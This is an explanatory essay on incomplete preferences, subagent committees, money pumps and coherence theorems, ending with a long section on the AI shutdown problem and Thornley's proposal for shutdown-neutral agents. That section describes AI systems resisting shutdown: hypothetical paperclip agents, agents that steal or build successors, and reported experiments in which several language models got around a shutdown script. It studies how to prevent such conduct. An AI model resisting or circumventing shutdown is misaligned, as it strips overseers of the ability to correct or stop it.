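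In the pizza committee, the mushroom member gains nothing when the committee adds pepperoni to a cheese pizza. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) showed that we can always choose a set of only Aumann utilities, so that every member strictly gains from any change the agent strictly prefers.

These theorems answer much of Wentworth's question about risk. But they assume independence, whereas he hoped to start from the fact that nobody can exploit the system. They also take the probabilities as given, so the members can't disagree about facts as Dai's two AIs did about the safe. And they describe preferences at a single moment, leaving out hidden state and any rule for keeping what one has.

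That rule matters when an agent has to choose between unranked options. A reader asked what the pizza agent would pick if it had neither pepperoni nor mushroom and had to take one. Wentworth answered that the agent's preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on its internal structure. Similarly, if someone offers a market $5,000 for five shares, any combination of shareholders could supply them.

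Alice and Bob could have kept independence by leaving Atlanta and Boston unranked. Danan and colleagues show that Harsanyi's theorem then no longer forces them to maximize one weighted sum of their utilities. But they would still have to choose where to live. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) describes a two-stage procedure for such cases. A group first looks for an option that is at least as good by every criterion in a set. If there isn't one, it judges each option by its least favourable criterion, a rule that always gives an answer but can violate independence.

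### What a single cycle does to the theorem

The customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion doesn't behave like any committee, however large. A committee makes a swap only if no member's score falls. After all three swaps it has its original pizza back, so every score is back where it started and can't have risen at any step. Every member must therefore be indifferent among the three pizzas, and the committee would also make the swaps in reverse, which the customer refuses to do.

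The effect of a cycle depends on which options it includes. Suppose someone prefers each of a thousand jobs to the one before it, but also prefers the first job to the last. A single utility function would fit every preference except that final one, which puts all thousand jobs on one cycle. A committee that makes every trade the person wants must then be indifferent among all the jobs. The theorem provides no way to decide which preference to treat as a mistake, so it doesn't cover an agent that is only approximately coherent, even if some committee would predict almost everything the agent does.

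An agent whose preferences have no cycles may still not behave like a committee. Suppose it would trade cheese for pepperoni and pepperoni for both toppings, but refuses to trade cheese directly for both. No committee does this, because a member that loses nothing in either of the first two trades loses nothing in the direct one. Wentworth avoids the problem by defining a preference as a path of arrows, which makes preferences transitive.

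Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, worked out what can replace the committee when transitivity fails. They group the utility functions into coalitions. The agent likes X at least as much as Y unless every member of some coalition prefers Y. To reproduce the pizza customer, take three members with these rankings, and let any two of them form a coalition:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
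|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
| 2 | Pineapple | Mushroom | Onion |
| 3 | Mushroom | Onion | Pineapple |

Two of the three prefer onion to pineapple, two prefer pineapple to mushroom, and two prefer mushroom to onion, so the coalitions produce the customer's cycle. Hara and colleagues prove that any preferences over lotteries that satisfy independence have a representation of this kind, provided the agent considers each lottery at least as good as itself. If we also assume transitivity and continuity, each coalition can have just one member, which brings back the veto. We can therefore still model an agent with cyclic preferences as a group of subagents, but because the coalition model allows cycles, we learn much less about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it fits the model.

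The customer might also notice that her trades are repeating and stop. Wentworth told a reader that an agent like this has no real cycle, because its memory of past trades is part of its state. Mushroom pizza before any trading is then a different state from mushroom pizza after three trades. The theorem applies again, but only because states are split by trading history.

### Is there a committee inside the agent?

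A program with no members and no negotiations can behave exactly like the pizza committee. It follows a single rule, accepting a new pizza if that pizza has every topping the old one had.

Even if the agent has members, its trades may not reveal what they want. If we replaced the two topping lovers with members that use the weak utility functions from earlier, the committee would make the same swaps among the four pizzas. Lotteries can tell the two committees apart. If someone offers a coin flip between mushroom and both in exchange for pepperoni, the pepperoni lover objects because its expected score falls from 1 to ½. The committee with the weak utility functions accepts, since one member expects 2.5 instead of 1 and the other expects 2 either way. Dubra and colleagues proved that preferences over lotteries determine the set of utilities almost uniquely. But a member whose utility is the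 average of two others' never objects unless one of them does, so behaviour can't reveal whether that member exists.

Wentworth suggested that his theorem gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many subagents with competing wants. A reader objected that subagent theories of the mind usually claim more than that people have incomplete preferences without cycles. Wentworth replied that if a brain consists of subagents, a mutation will mostly change what they want, and the brain will still avoid cycles. In most other designs, he argued, a mutation is likely to create a cycle and waste resources. He conjectured that behaviour like a committee's generally won't evolve without a structure like a committee's. The pizza program is a problem for this conjecture, because changing which toppings it checks never creates a cycle.

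The veto may also describe people poorly. One reader of *Why Subagents?* thought that unanimity suited an unusually unified mind, but that in people who act against their own better judgment, groups of subagents seem to struggle for control. Another suggested that only some subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision, and that the mind looks like a unanimous committee if we ignore the rest.

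Wentworth would like to settle the matter with an AI that could calculate a person's preferences from a scan of every connection in their brain. He doubts that either picture is complete, but he would bet that the AI would find something closer to several negotiating optimizers than to a single one.

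## Will a committee of subagents turn into a single utility maximizer?

In 2019, Wentworth reasoned that his committee could remain a committee because nobody can exploit it. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argued that it probably wouldn't, because its members can gain by signing contracts with each other. Once they have signed enough contracts, the committee behaves like a single utility maximizer. The idea came from Soares. Wentworth concluded that his model of markets was wrong because it let traders exchange goods but not make contracts.

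### Trading one veto for another

The authors lend their first names to a committee of two, who have to share a pizza.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

From time to time someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, chosen at random, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. They will trade mushroom for pepperoni, but John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni.

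Suppose John and David each agree to give up their veto. Whether both benefit depends on how often each offer is made. Say that on 10 percent of evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, and on another 20 percent they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers pepperoni. The table shows how different contracts change the share of evenings that end with each pizza, in percentage points, and how they change each man's average utility.

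| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John | David |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give up their vetoes | −10 | −10 | +20 | +0.3 | 0 |
| John gives up his, David has a 50% chance of giving up his | −10 | 0 | +10 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

David has no reason to sign the simple contract, because he would lose anchovy twice as often as he gained it. Randomizing solves this. When they sign, John gives up his veto for good and David tosses a coin to decide whether to give up his. On average, anchovy now replaces mushroom as often as pepperoni replaces anchovy, so they eat as much anchovy as before. The only overall change is that 10 percent of evenings end with pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, whatever the exact sizes of their utilities.

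This works for other frequencies too, as long as both offers sometimes come up. If giving up both vetoes would make anchovy rarer, David keeps his with some probability, and if it would make anchovy more common, John keeps his with some probability. The amount of anchovy changes smoothly with that probability, so some value leaves the amount unchanged.

### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers a state B to a state A but ranks neither against a third state C. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The owner of the wedding album also has strongly incomplete preferences, since she ranks neither the Fabergé egg nor the egg plus a dollar against the album.

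No utility function fits such preferences, even if we let unranked states have equal utility. Mushroom and pepperoni would each need the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other.

If preferences contain no cycles and are not strongly incomplete, a utility function fits them. The proof groups together states that the agent doesn't rank against each other. Each state belongs to exactly one group. Otherwise, there would be states X, Y and Z where the agent doesn't rank Y against either X or Z but prefers X to Z, which is strong incompleteness.

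Now suppose the agent prefers some state s in one group to some state t in another. Then it must also prefer any other state s′ in the first group to t. It has to rank s′ against t because they are in different groups. If it preferred t to s′, it would also prefer s to s′, but those two are unranked because they are in the same group. The same reasoning applies to the other states in t's group. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and we can number them from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

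The contract gets John and David to this point however the coin lands. If David gives up his veto, they rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked, but both now rank above mushroom, so we can give them equal utility. With more states, a single contract may not be enough. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee with any strong incompleteness left could always improve its contract, so it has no reason to stop until none is left.

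They count even an agent that refuses to swap in either direction between two states of equal utility as a utility maximizer, because a tiny trading cost would make any indifferent agent refuse too. By this definition, the agent in *Why Subagents?* that wouldn't trade pepperoni for mushroom is already a utility maximizer, with a utility of 0 for cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both.

That changes once the agent can be offered lotteries. The agent prefers a 99 percent chance of mushroom and a 1 percent chance of both toppings to mushroom for certain, but it ranks neither against pepperoni. So its preferences over lotteries are strongly incomplete, and the argument for a contract applies again. The proof gives only a ranking of states and doesn't show that the agent will evaluate lotteries by their expected utility.

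### What the contract needs

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several of its assumptions, including that John and David agree on how likely each offer is. Suppose John expects the anchovy offer on 20 percent of evenings and the pepperoni offer on 10 percent, while David expects the reverse. Given their utilities, John gains from a contract only if David is more likely than John to give up his veto, and David gains only if he is less likely to, so no contract of this kind suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who disagree about the odds could bet with each other and use the winnings to make a deal possible, but they don't work this out.

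Even if the subagents share beliefs, they have to agree on terms. In the original example, if John always gives up his veto, both gain whenever David's chance of giving up his is between 25 and 100 percent, but John wants that chance to be higher than David does. Nash bargaining, with no contract as the disagreement point, would set the chance at 62.5 percent. If each holds out for better terms, they may not sign a contract at all. Wentworth and Lorell accept that if bargaining breaks down, the committee would stay as it was.

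The contract also has to be binding, because if David loses the coin toss and someone then offers him pepperoni for his anchovy, he would rather refuse. In this example each does better by keeping his own veto, whatever the other does, so without enforcement they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Binding commitments might be easier between parts of a single agent than between two people, since the agent may be able to rewrite its own decision procedure.

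The value of a pizza to John and David may also change during the evening. If many vegetarians are offering to trade sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, John and David should value a mushroom pizza for the sausage pizza they can get for it. That value falls as closing time approaches, or if they learn that the vegetarians have gone home. A contract would then have to specify what each of them will do at each time and after each piece of news.

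This argument leads to a challenge for economists: "If there's no representative agent, then why ain't you rich yet?" If a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing gains that a contract could provide, so anyone who arranged the contract could charge a fee. One answer is that designing such contracts and persuading people to sign them is expensive. If this costs more than the traders would gain, nobody can profit from arranging the contracts, and the market can continue without a utility function.

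### Is the veto to blame?

A more important assumption is that John and David are short-sighted when they trade, judging each offer as though it were the last, but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build an AI that accepts being shut down, thinks this short-sightedness causes the loss.

His argument begins with the usual money pump for completeness, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. A woman who owns the Fabergé egg can trade it for the wedding album, then trade the album plus a dollar to get the egg back. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she might make both and end up a dollar poorer. But unlike the pizza customer with cyclic preferences, she could avoid the loss by refusing either trade without going against her preferences.

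*There are no coherence theorems* proposes that she protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she gives up the egg for the album, she then keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided they are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices.

Suppose she turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and B is worse than A. Under the policy, she takes C. This would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and she would have kept A because she would have foreseen that both options were worse.

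Wentworth's committee avoids Chang's pump in a simpler way, by refusing to give up the egg. That fails if the last offer is the egg plus a dollar instead of the egg minus a dollar. The committee prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but it can get the dollar only by first swapping the egg for the album. It vetoes that swap and keeps the plain egg.

A contract would fix this, but so would Thornley's Caprice Rule, which compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another one leads to a result that every member likes at least as much and some member likes more. It then picks arbitrarily among the rest. Here the possible results are the egg, the album, and the egg with a dollar. The rule excludes only the plain egg, so she takes the album and then either keeps it or trades it for the egg with a dollar. She avoids the dominated plan without ranking the album against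 either version of the egg.

The Caprice Rule protects an agent that can see the later offer, and an agent that can't see it doesn't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. This leaves the contract argument with a narrower claim, that a far-sighted designer could decide to complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell have this possibility in mind, and they mention evolution and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, as processes that might fill the designer's role. Thornley grants that this could happen, but the coherence arguments were meant to show that an advanced agent would correct itself.

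Even for the designer, completing the preferences may not help. Suppose the agent must first choose between the egg and the album. Half the time, choosing the album leads to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, and the other half, choosing the egg leads to an offer of the album plus a dollar. If a short-sighted agent takes the egg with probability p, the chance that it misses an offer of the same item plus a dollar is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. Giving it a firm preference changes p but not the chance of a mistake.

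### What philosophers say about the pump

Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a money pump that can run forever. Suppose someone has no preference between bowling and a picnic, even if the picnic gets slightly better. She swaps bowling for the picnic, pays ten cents for a better picnic, swaps that for bowling, and starts again. Each trade is permissible if her only rule is to avoid any option that is worse than another on offer. Thornley's policy rules out the third trade, because it would leave her with bowling minus ten cents, which is worse than the bowling she gave up.

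Bales and colleagues set this problem aside but suggest that sticking to plans or taking past choices into account might solve it. They also argue that completeness may not be a sensible standard, because there are infinitely many possible outcomes and an agent with limited computing power cannot rank them all consistently.

Gustafsson defends his money pump for completeness with a principle of precaution, under which an agent should avoid a situation where it could permissibly make itself worse off but can't make itself better off. Thornley's album owner would break this principle by going on to a choice that includes the egg minus a dollar. But she controls that choice and can decline the worse egg. The principle is more convincing for someone who can't rely on her future self to remember what she gave up.

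### Offers nobody can foresee

Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will be available. Even an agent that thinks carefully about the future may not know whether it can exchange the album for a better egg. Thornley replied that the agent can treat each first step as a lottery over where it might lead.

His example is a person choosing a career based on love and money. A job in accounting scores 0 for love and 10 for money, and a job in music scores 10 for love and 0 for money. She isn't sure how to weigh the two, so we can model her as a committee. One member gives love a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, and the other does the reverse. The first scores accounting at 6 and music at 4, and the second scores accounting at 4 and music at 6, so she has no preference.

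Suppose that if she turns down accounting, she has an even chance of getting an accounting job with a money score of 11, and otherwise becomes a musician. The members value this gamble at 5.3 and 5.2. One member scores the ordinary accounting job at 4, so that member prefers the gamble, but the other doesn't. So she may keep the ordinary job, and by Thornley's definition she hasn't followed a dominated strategy.

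One reader thought she should prefer the gamble because it might turn out better and would never turn out worse. She would get either a better accounting job or a career that she doesn't consider worse.

That principle produces a cycle. Imagine small pay rises and pay cuts in both careers, and let a coin settle each gamble:

1. She should prefer music to a gamble that gives music with a pay cut on heads and accounting with a rise on tails. Music is better on heads, and on tails the results are unranked.
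2. She should prefer that gamble to accounting, because it is better on tails and unranked on heads.
3. She should prefer accounting to a gamble that gives accounting with a pay cut on heads and music with a rise on tails.
4. She should prefer this last gamble to music, which brings her back to the start.

*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* considers a weaker principle, that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another. It argues that this principle is also a problem, because any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences that obeys it will violate transitivity, and that the resulting money pump is more serious than the one for completeness.

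The title refers to a puzzle, restated here with the egg and the album. A coin toss decided which went in the left box and which in the right, and you don't know how it landed. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The puzzle is whether you have to choose the left box.

Whichever way the coin landed, you are choosing between the egg and the album, and a dollar isn't enough to decide between them. Bales and colleagues therefore think you may take either box. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits any action that does no worse than the alternatives in every possible state.

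Each box gives you a 50 percent chance of the egg and a 50 percent chance of the album, but the left box adds a dollar to either prize. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) argues that you must take the left box. A committee of expected utility maximizers would agree, since every member who values money expects more utility from the left box.

A committee can also prefer a lottery to an option without preferring any of the lottery's outcomes to that option. Suppose the woman choosing a career could also become a teacher, which scores 4.5 for both love and money. Her committee members disagree about whether teaching is better than accounting, and about whether it is better than music, so she has no preference between teaching and either career. But each member values a coin toss between accounting and music at 5, so she prefers the toss to teaching.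 *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this: if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that, when the range of options is rich enough, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this axiom and independence.

These disputes affect what counts as a loss in the argument between Wentworth and Thornley. An agent has less reason to complete its preferences if it may keep the accounting job even though a gamble would never have left it with something worse. A principle that forbids this choice has to avoid the cycle described above.

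### Petersen's theorem

Thornley's argument covered fairly simple decisions. Sami Petersen proved a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. An agent can be invulnerable without complete or even transitive preferences, as long as it has no cycles of "at least as good as" that contain a strict preference. A single such cycle breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is only roughly free of them.

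The agent follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, it considers the plans still open to it and discards any that are worse than another, along with any that are exactly as good as a discarded one. It then discards any remaining plan that it previously considered worse than another remaining plan. It can follow any plan that is left.

Petersen proves that this makes the agent invulnerable under several ways of planning. The agent can look ahead and make a fresh plan at each step, as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent will do afterwards. Without that condition, it can use backward induction, as the pizza customer did when she worked back from the last offer. Here the rule must refer to earlier comparisons, because an agent that uses backward induction with the simpler rule can still miss a sure gain.

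Wentworth had suspected that Thornley's examples worked only because their decision trees were small. Petersen's result holds for finite trees of any size, including those with chance events. It also allows for the agent being wrong about its situation. The agent may then make mistakes, but so would an agent with complete preferences and the same false beliefs. So avoiding dominated strategies does not, in general, require a utility function.

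### Do the gaps close over time?

An agent that remembers what it turned down might still come to act as though its preferences were complete. A reader of Thornley's post thought that each arbitrary choice would add a new preference, until none were missing. Petersen calls this trammelling.

He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices it may face. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule standing five metres from both a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up. But it was equally free to choose the hay, and walking towards the water doesn't give it a preference for the water. This part of the case is a philosophical argument, not a theorem.

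Unexpected offers are harder. Suppose the album's owner chose it over the egg plus a dollar, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers her the plain egg for the album. She still doesn't rank these two, but the plain egg is worse than the egg plus a dollar, which she turned down, so the rule requires her to keep the album. Petersen agrees that this is trammelling, and he proves limits on it. If new choices bring no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. If they do bring new outcomes, and the outcomes divide into classes with every pair ranked inside a class and no pair ranked across classes, then the agent can always choose arbitrarily between the best outcomes of different classes.

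John and David don't meet that last condition. They rank cheese below every other pizza, so mushroom and anchovy would have to be in the same class as cheese, yet they don't rank mushroom against anchovy. The album's owner doesn't meet it either if a large enough sum would make her choose the egg. The limit therefore applies to agents whose classes are completely separate, a much stronger condition than having incomplete preferences. It also assumes no chance events.

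Wentworth objected instead that Petersen's agent completes its preferences at the beginning, when it picks a plan, and acts like a maximizer from then on. In his view, the other permissible plans make no difference if the agent works to carry out the one it chose.

Petersen answered that a complete ranking would predict the wrong choices in other situations. If the agent is offered an egg, an egg plus a dollar, or an album, it may take either of the last two. A maximizer that was indifferent between those two could do the same, but it would always choose the album plus a dollar over the egg plus a dollar, while Petersen's agent might choose either. This shows that no single ranking describes everything the agent might do. It doesn't fully answer Wentworth, who was worried about what the agent does after it has settled on a plan. Their exchange left open whether the agent's observable behaviour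 would still show the preference gaps that a safety proposal needs.

Thornley also concedes that although an agent that follows the Caprice Rule has no reason to complete its preferences, it may have no reason to resist if its training completes them. An agent that prefers A to B normally has a reason to protect that preference, because if it came to prefer B, it would later make choices that it now considers worse. Filling a gap in its preferences would not lead to such choices. If the woman with the egg came to prefer the album, she would only start choosing something she already considered acceptable.

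The content of the resulting utility function would also matter. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that an agent can have a utility function over its whole history, including its own actions, and not only over the resources it ends up with. A trading program could maximize expected utility and still give up profit to avoid certain kinds of trade. John and David's contract would turn them into a maximizer, but only of their agreed ranking of pizzas.

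## Can incomplete preferences or opposed subagents make an AI accept shutdown?

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from a practical problem. People will want to turn off an AI system that starts doing harm, and a capable system may try to stop them. In 2015 Soares and three colleagues called an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) takes up the narrower problem of creating an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The difficulty is getting a useful AI not to tamper with its button, since an AI that did nothing would never tamper with it.

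### Why an agent would tamper with its off switch

Thornley imagines an AI that cares only about making paperclips and knows that people are about to turn it off. It can let them, or it can resist by using resources that would otherwise make one paperclip.

| | Chance of a short life | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
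| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximizer resists shutdown if it prefers to run for longer, and might press the shutdown button itself if it prefers to run for less time. It has no reason to do either only if both outcomes are exactly equally good, and one extra paperclip in either outcome would break the tie.

Thornley has proved a theorem to this effect, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out and criticizes. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The theorem makes six assumptions:

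- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It likes a higher chance of something better.
- Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference to it.
- It plans by backward induction.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Such an agent reliably prevents the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and reliably causes the button to be pressed if it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed.

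Thorstad thinks the last assumption is doubtful once people have asked the agent to stop. An agent that cares about their wishes won't regard obeying and defying them as equally good. Even an agent that doesn't mind tampering should treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thornley agrees that developers should try to build AI that wants what people want, or that dislikes resisting shutdown. But both depend on complicated human preferences that training may fail to instil, so he offers his proposal as an additional safeguard. Thorstad replies that an AI could be far from perfectly aligned and still listen to an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

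Experiments on language models don't settle this. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three 2025 models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the script in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to shut down. Confusion about the instructions may therefore explain much of the resistance.

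### No preference between a short life and a long one

Thornley calls a possible life of the agent a trajectory, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. In a long life, the paperclip maker would prefer three paperclips to two, but it would have no preference between one paperclip in a short life and a million in a long one. The owner of the wedding album similarly lacks a preference between some options, though a large enough sum would presumably give her one.

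Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random, whereas Wentworth's pizza agent kept whatever it had. POST alone therefore doesn't make an agent safe. If resisting shutdown guaranteed a long life and complying guaranteed a short one, the agent would sometimes resist.

Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces such a choice. Whatever it does, it will assign at least a tiny probability to every possible length, because if it ruled one out completely, no evidence could change its mind. It therefore chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths with different probabilities. From there, the argument has five steps.

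1. The agent has preferences only between lotteries that cover the same lengths. Developers could train this directly. It also follows from POST if the agent's preferences have no cycles and satisfy two further conditions, one of which is the axiom of negative dominance from the previous section.
2. If the agent has no preference among several lotteries, it won't pay to make one of them more likely. A traveller who is happy to let a coin decide between the beach and the mountains won't bribe anyone to bias the coin.
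3. The agent is therefore neutral, meaning that it never pays to shift probability between different lengths of life. If one option is at least as good as another for every length, and better for some length, the agent chooses it. *The Shutdown Problem* called a similar principle Timestep Dominance and treated it as the core of the proposal.
4. When the agent has more than two options, it never chooses one that it likes less than another on offer.
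5. Resisting shutdown always costs something. For every way of resisting, there is a way of complying that is at least as good for every length and better for some length.

In the table, complying gives the agent one paperclip instead of none in a short life, and three instead of two in a long life. The agent therefore complies, even though it expects to make fewer paperclips by doing so.

The second step is the crucial one, and a committee of expected utility maximizers wouldn't satisfy it. Suppose one member counts paperclips, while another subtracts ten from the count if the life is long. They agree about any two lives of the same length. But the first expects 1.8 from resisting and 1.2 from complying, while the second expects −7.2 from resisting and 0.2 from complying. The committee has no preference between the two, so it might do either. By Dubra and colleagues' theorem, a neutral agent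 must therefore violate transitivity, independence or continuity, and Thornley assumes only a weak form of independence.

Neutrality also doesn't settle many ordinary choices. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 today, or nothing today and $3 tomorrow. The first option is better if shutdown comes tonight, and the second is better if it comes later. Thornley adds assumptions that let the agent weigh these possibilities against each other, so that it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probability of each shutdown time. If it gives the two possibilities equal weight, it chooses the second option, because the average of $0 and $3 is more than the $1 it would otherwise earn in both cases. Thornley compares this agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment. She would still save for next year, but she wouldn't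 take precautions that only affect how long she lives.

With these additions, the agent's preferences are complete over all the choices it will actually face after training, and gaps remain only between options it never encounters. Thornley relies on the agent sticking to its plans to avoid money pumps, so the agent doesn't need to fill these gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* has a theorem supporting the claim that an agent can avoid money pumps this way.

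### When a neutral agent might still resist

An agent could block its off switch by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of it because that is the cheapest site. Thornley proposes installing several independent switches.

A more awkward exception arises if successful resistance would be evidence of the agent's own power. Suppose the agent thinks an agent strong enough to resist could also make ten paperclips later. Then resisting looks better in a long life and worse in a short one, and neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley answers that escaping shutdown with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

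The agent may also arrange in advance to survive only if things go well. Suppose it has earned $2 and a coin is about to be tossed. If the coin lands heads, the agent will have a long life but earn nothing more. If it lands tails, the agent has an 80 percent chance of early shutdown, but will earn another $3 if it survives. It could build a robot now to cut that chance to 20 percent. The robot would raise average earnings in a long life from $2.50 to $3.33, because a larger share of long lives would include the extra $3. Earnings in a short life are $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot if it is free. If it gives long and short lives equal weight, it will pay up to about 41 cents. Thornley expects such arrangements to cost more than this in practice, and thinks people could easily spot the cheapest ones.

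Neutral agents are also reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn $100 more if it isn't shut down early. Honest work carries a 1 percent chance of early shutdown and theft a 99 percent chance, so the expected earnings are $100 and $3. The neutral agent steals because theft earns it $1 more whether it is shut down early ($2 instead of $1) or not ($102 instead of $101). Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is reasonable for small thefts, but it doesn't help if the reckless act causes irreversible harm before anyone can shut the agent down.

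One commenter on *The Shutdown Problem* raised a similar worry about an agent that builds a successor. Because the agent plans for a long life as though it had already escaped shutdown, it may imagine a world in which people let it do whatever it likes, and so build the successor openly. The commenter also doubted that training could make an AI care about such unlikely possibilities. Thornley responds to the general worry about successors by arguing that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral. To build a non-neutral successor, the agent would have to run its own training process, which people could watch for.

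### Training agents to choose at random

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does, often produces agents that always take the same action in the same situation. Thornley's method is to reward the agent less each time it repeats a run length, while hiding its earlier choices from it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) call this scheme DReST in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. It worked well on simple agents.

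As an invented example, suppose an agent plays four rounds, each of which can be short or long. A round is worth 1 point if the agent does as well as possible for that length, but each earlier round of the same length reduces the reward by 10 percent. If the agent always chooses long, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44 points. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it earns about 3.71 on average. Alternating would earn 3.8, but an agent that can't remember its last choice can't alternate, so choosing at random is the best it can do.

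In 2026 a group led by Carissa Cullen, which included Thornley, trained agents with neural networks in this way. As Thorstad describes the task, the agent moves around a small grid and collects coins, and it can step on a button that makes the game longer. The group scored agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths they choose:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

Here Pr(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each length half the time scores 1, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects for the length it chose, averaged over lengths. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. The group also worked with large language models, though Thorstad discusses only the gridworlds.

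An agent can score high on Neutrality and still have a noticeable bias. An agent that chooses the long game 60 percent of the time scores 0.97, while one that chooses it 90 percent of the time scores 0.47. The score also measures whether the agent chooses at random between lengths, which is POST, not whether it would give something up to change the probability of each length.

Thorstad's main complaint is that Usefulness ignores the coins an agent misses by playing a shorter game. Suppose a short game allows one coin, and pressing a button leads to a long game that allows two. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to press the button and collects both coins. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both agents score 1 for Usefulness, because each collects everything available in the time it has. If the long game held 100 coins, the averages would be 100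 and 50.5. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be richer that way. Cullen's group knew that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

Thornley denies that his agent makes the tax dodger's mistake. The dodger prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail, so he should care about the odds of jail. The POST agent has no preference between a short life and a long one, so it loses nothing by its own preferences. But its users may well prefer that it have a long one, in which case they do lose something. Whether they should accept that loss depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown when it matters, which Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

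### Almost neutral

Thornley's proof assumes an exactly neutral agent. Consider instead one that mostly ignores the odds of a long life but gives a small weight ε to ordinary expected utility. In the paperclip example, resisting adds 0.8 to the chance of a long life. If D is the number of extra paperclips a long life brings and c is the cost of resisting, this agent resists when

0.8 × ε × D > c

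With D = 2 and c = 1, as in the table, the AI complies unless ε is above 62.5 percent. If resisting means giving up only a hundredth of a paperclip, an ε of 0.7 percent is enough to make it resist. If a long life brings a million extra paperclips, it will give up one paperclip to resist when ε is just over one in 800,000. A small departure from neutrality is harmless when the AI must give up a lot to resist and has little to gain, but a powerful AI may be able to gain a great deal while giving up very little.

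Other agents might be perfectly neutral most of the time but lapse at random. If an agent has a hundred chances to disable its shutdown button permanently, and each time has a 1 percent chance of acting like an ordinary maximizer, it has about a 63 percent chance of disabling the button. People can't correct that lapse afterwards.

Training an agent to dislike resisting shutdown would help in both cases. If the agent is exactly neutral about how long it runs, even a weak and patchy dislike is useful, because the slightest dislike is enough to decide against resisting. An almost neutral agent needs a dislike strong enough to outweigh whatever interest it still has in a longer life.

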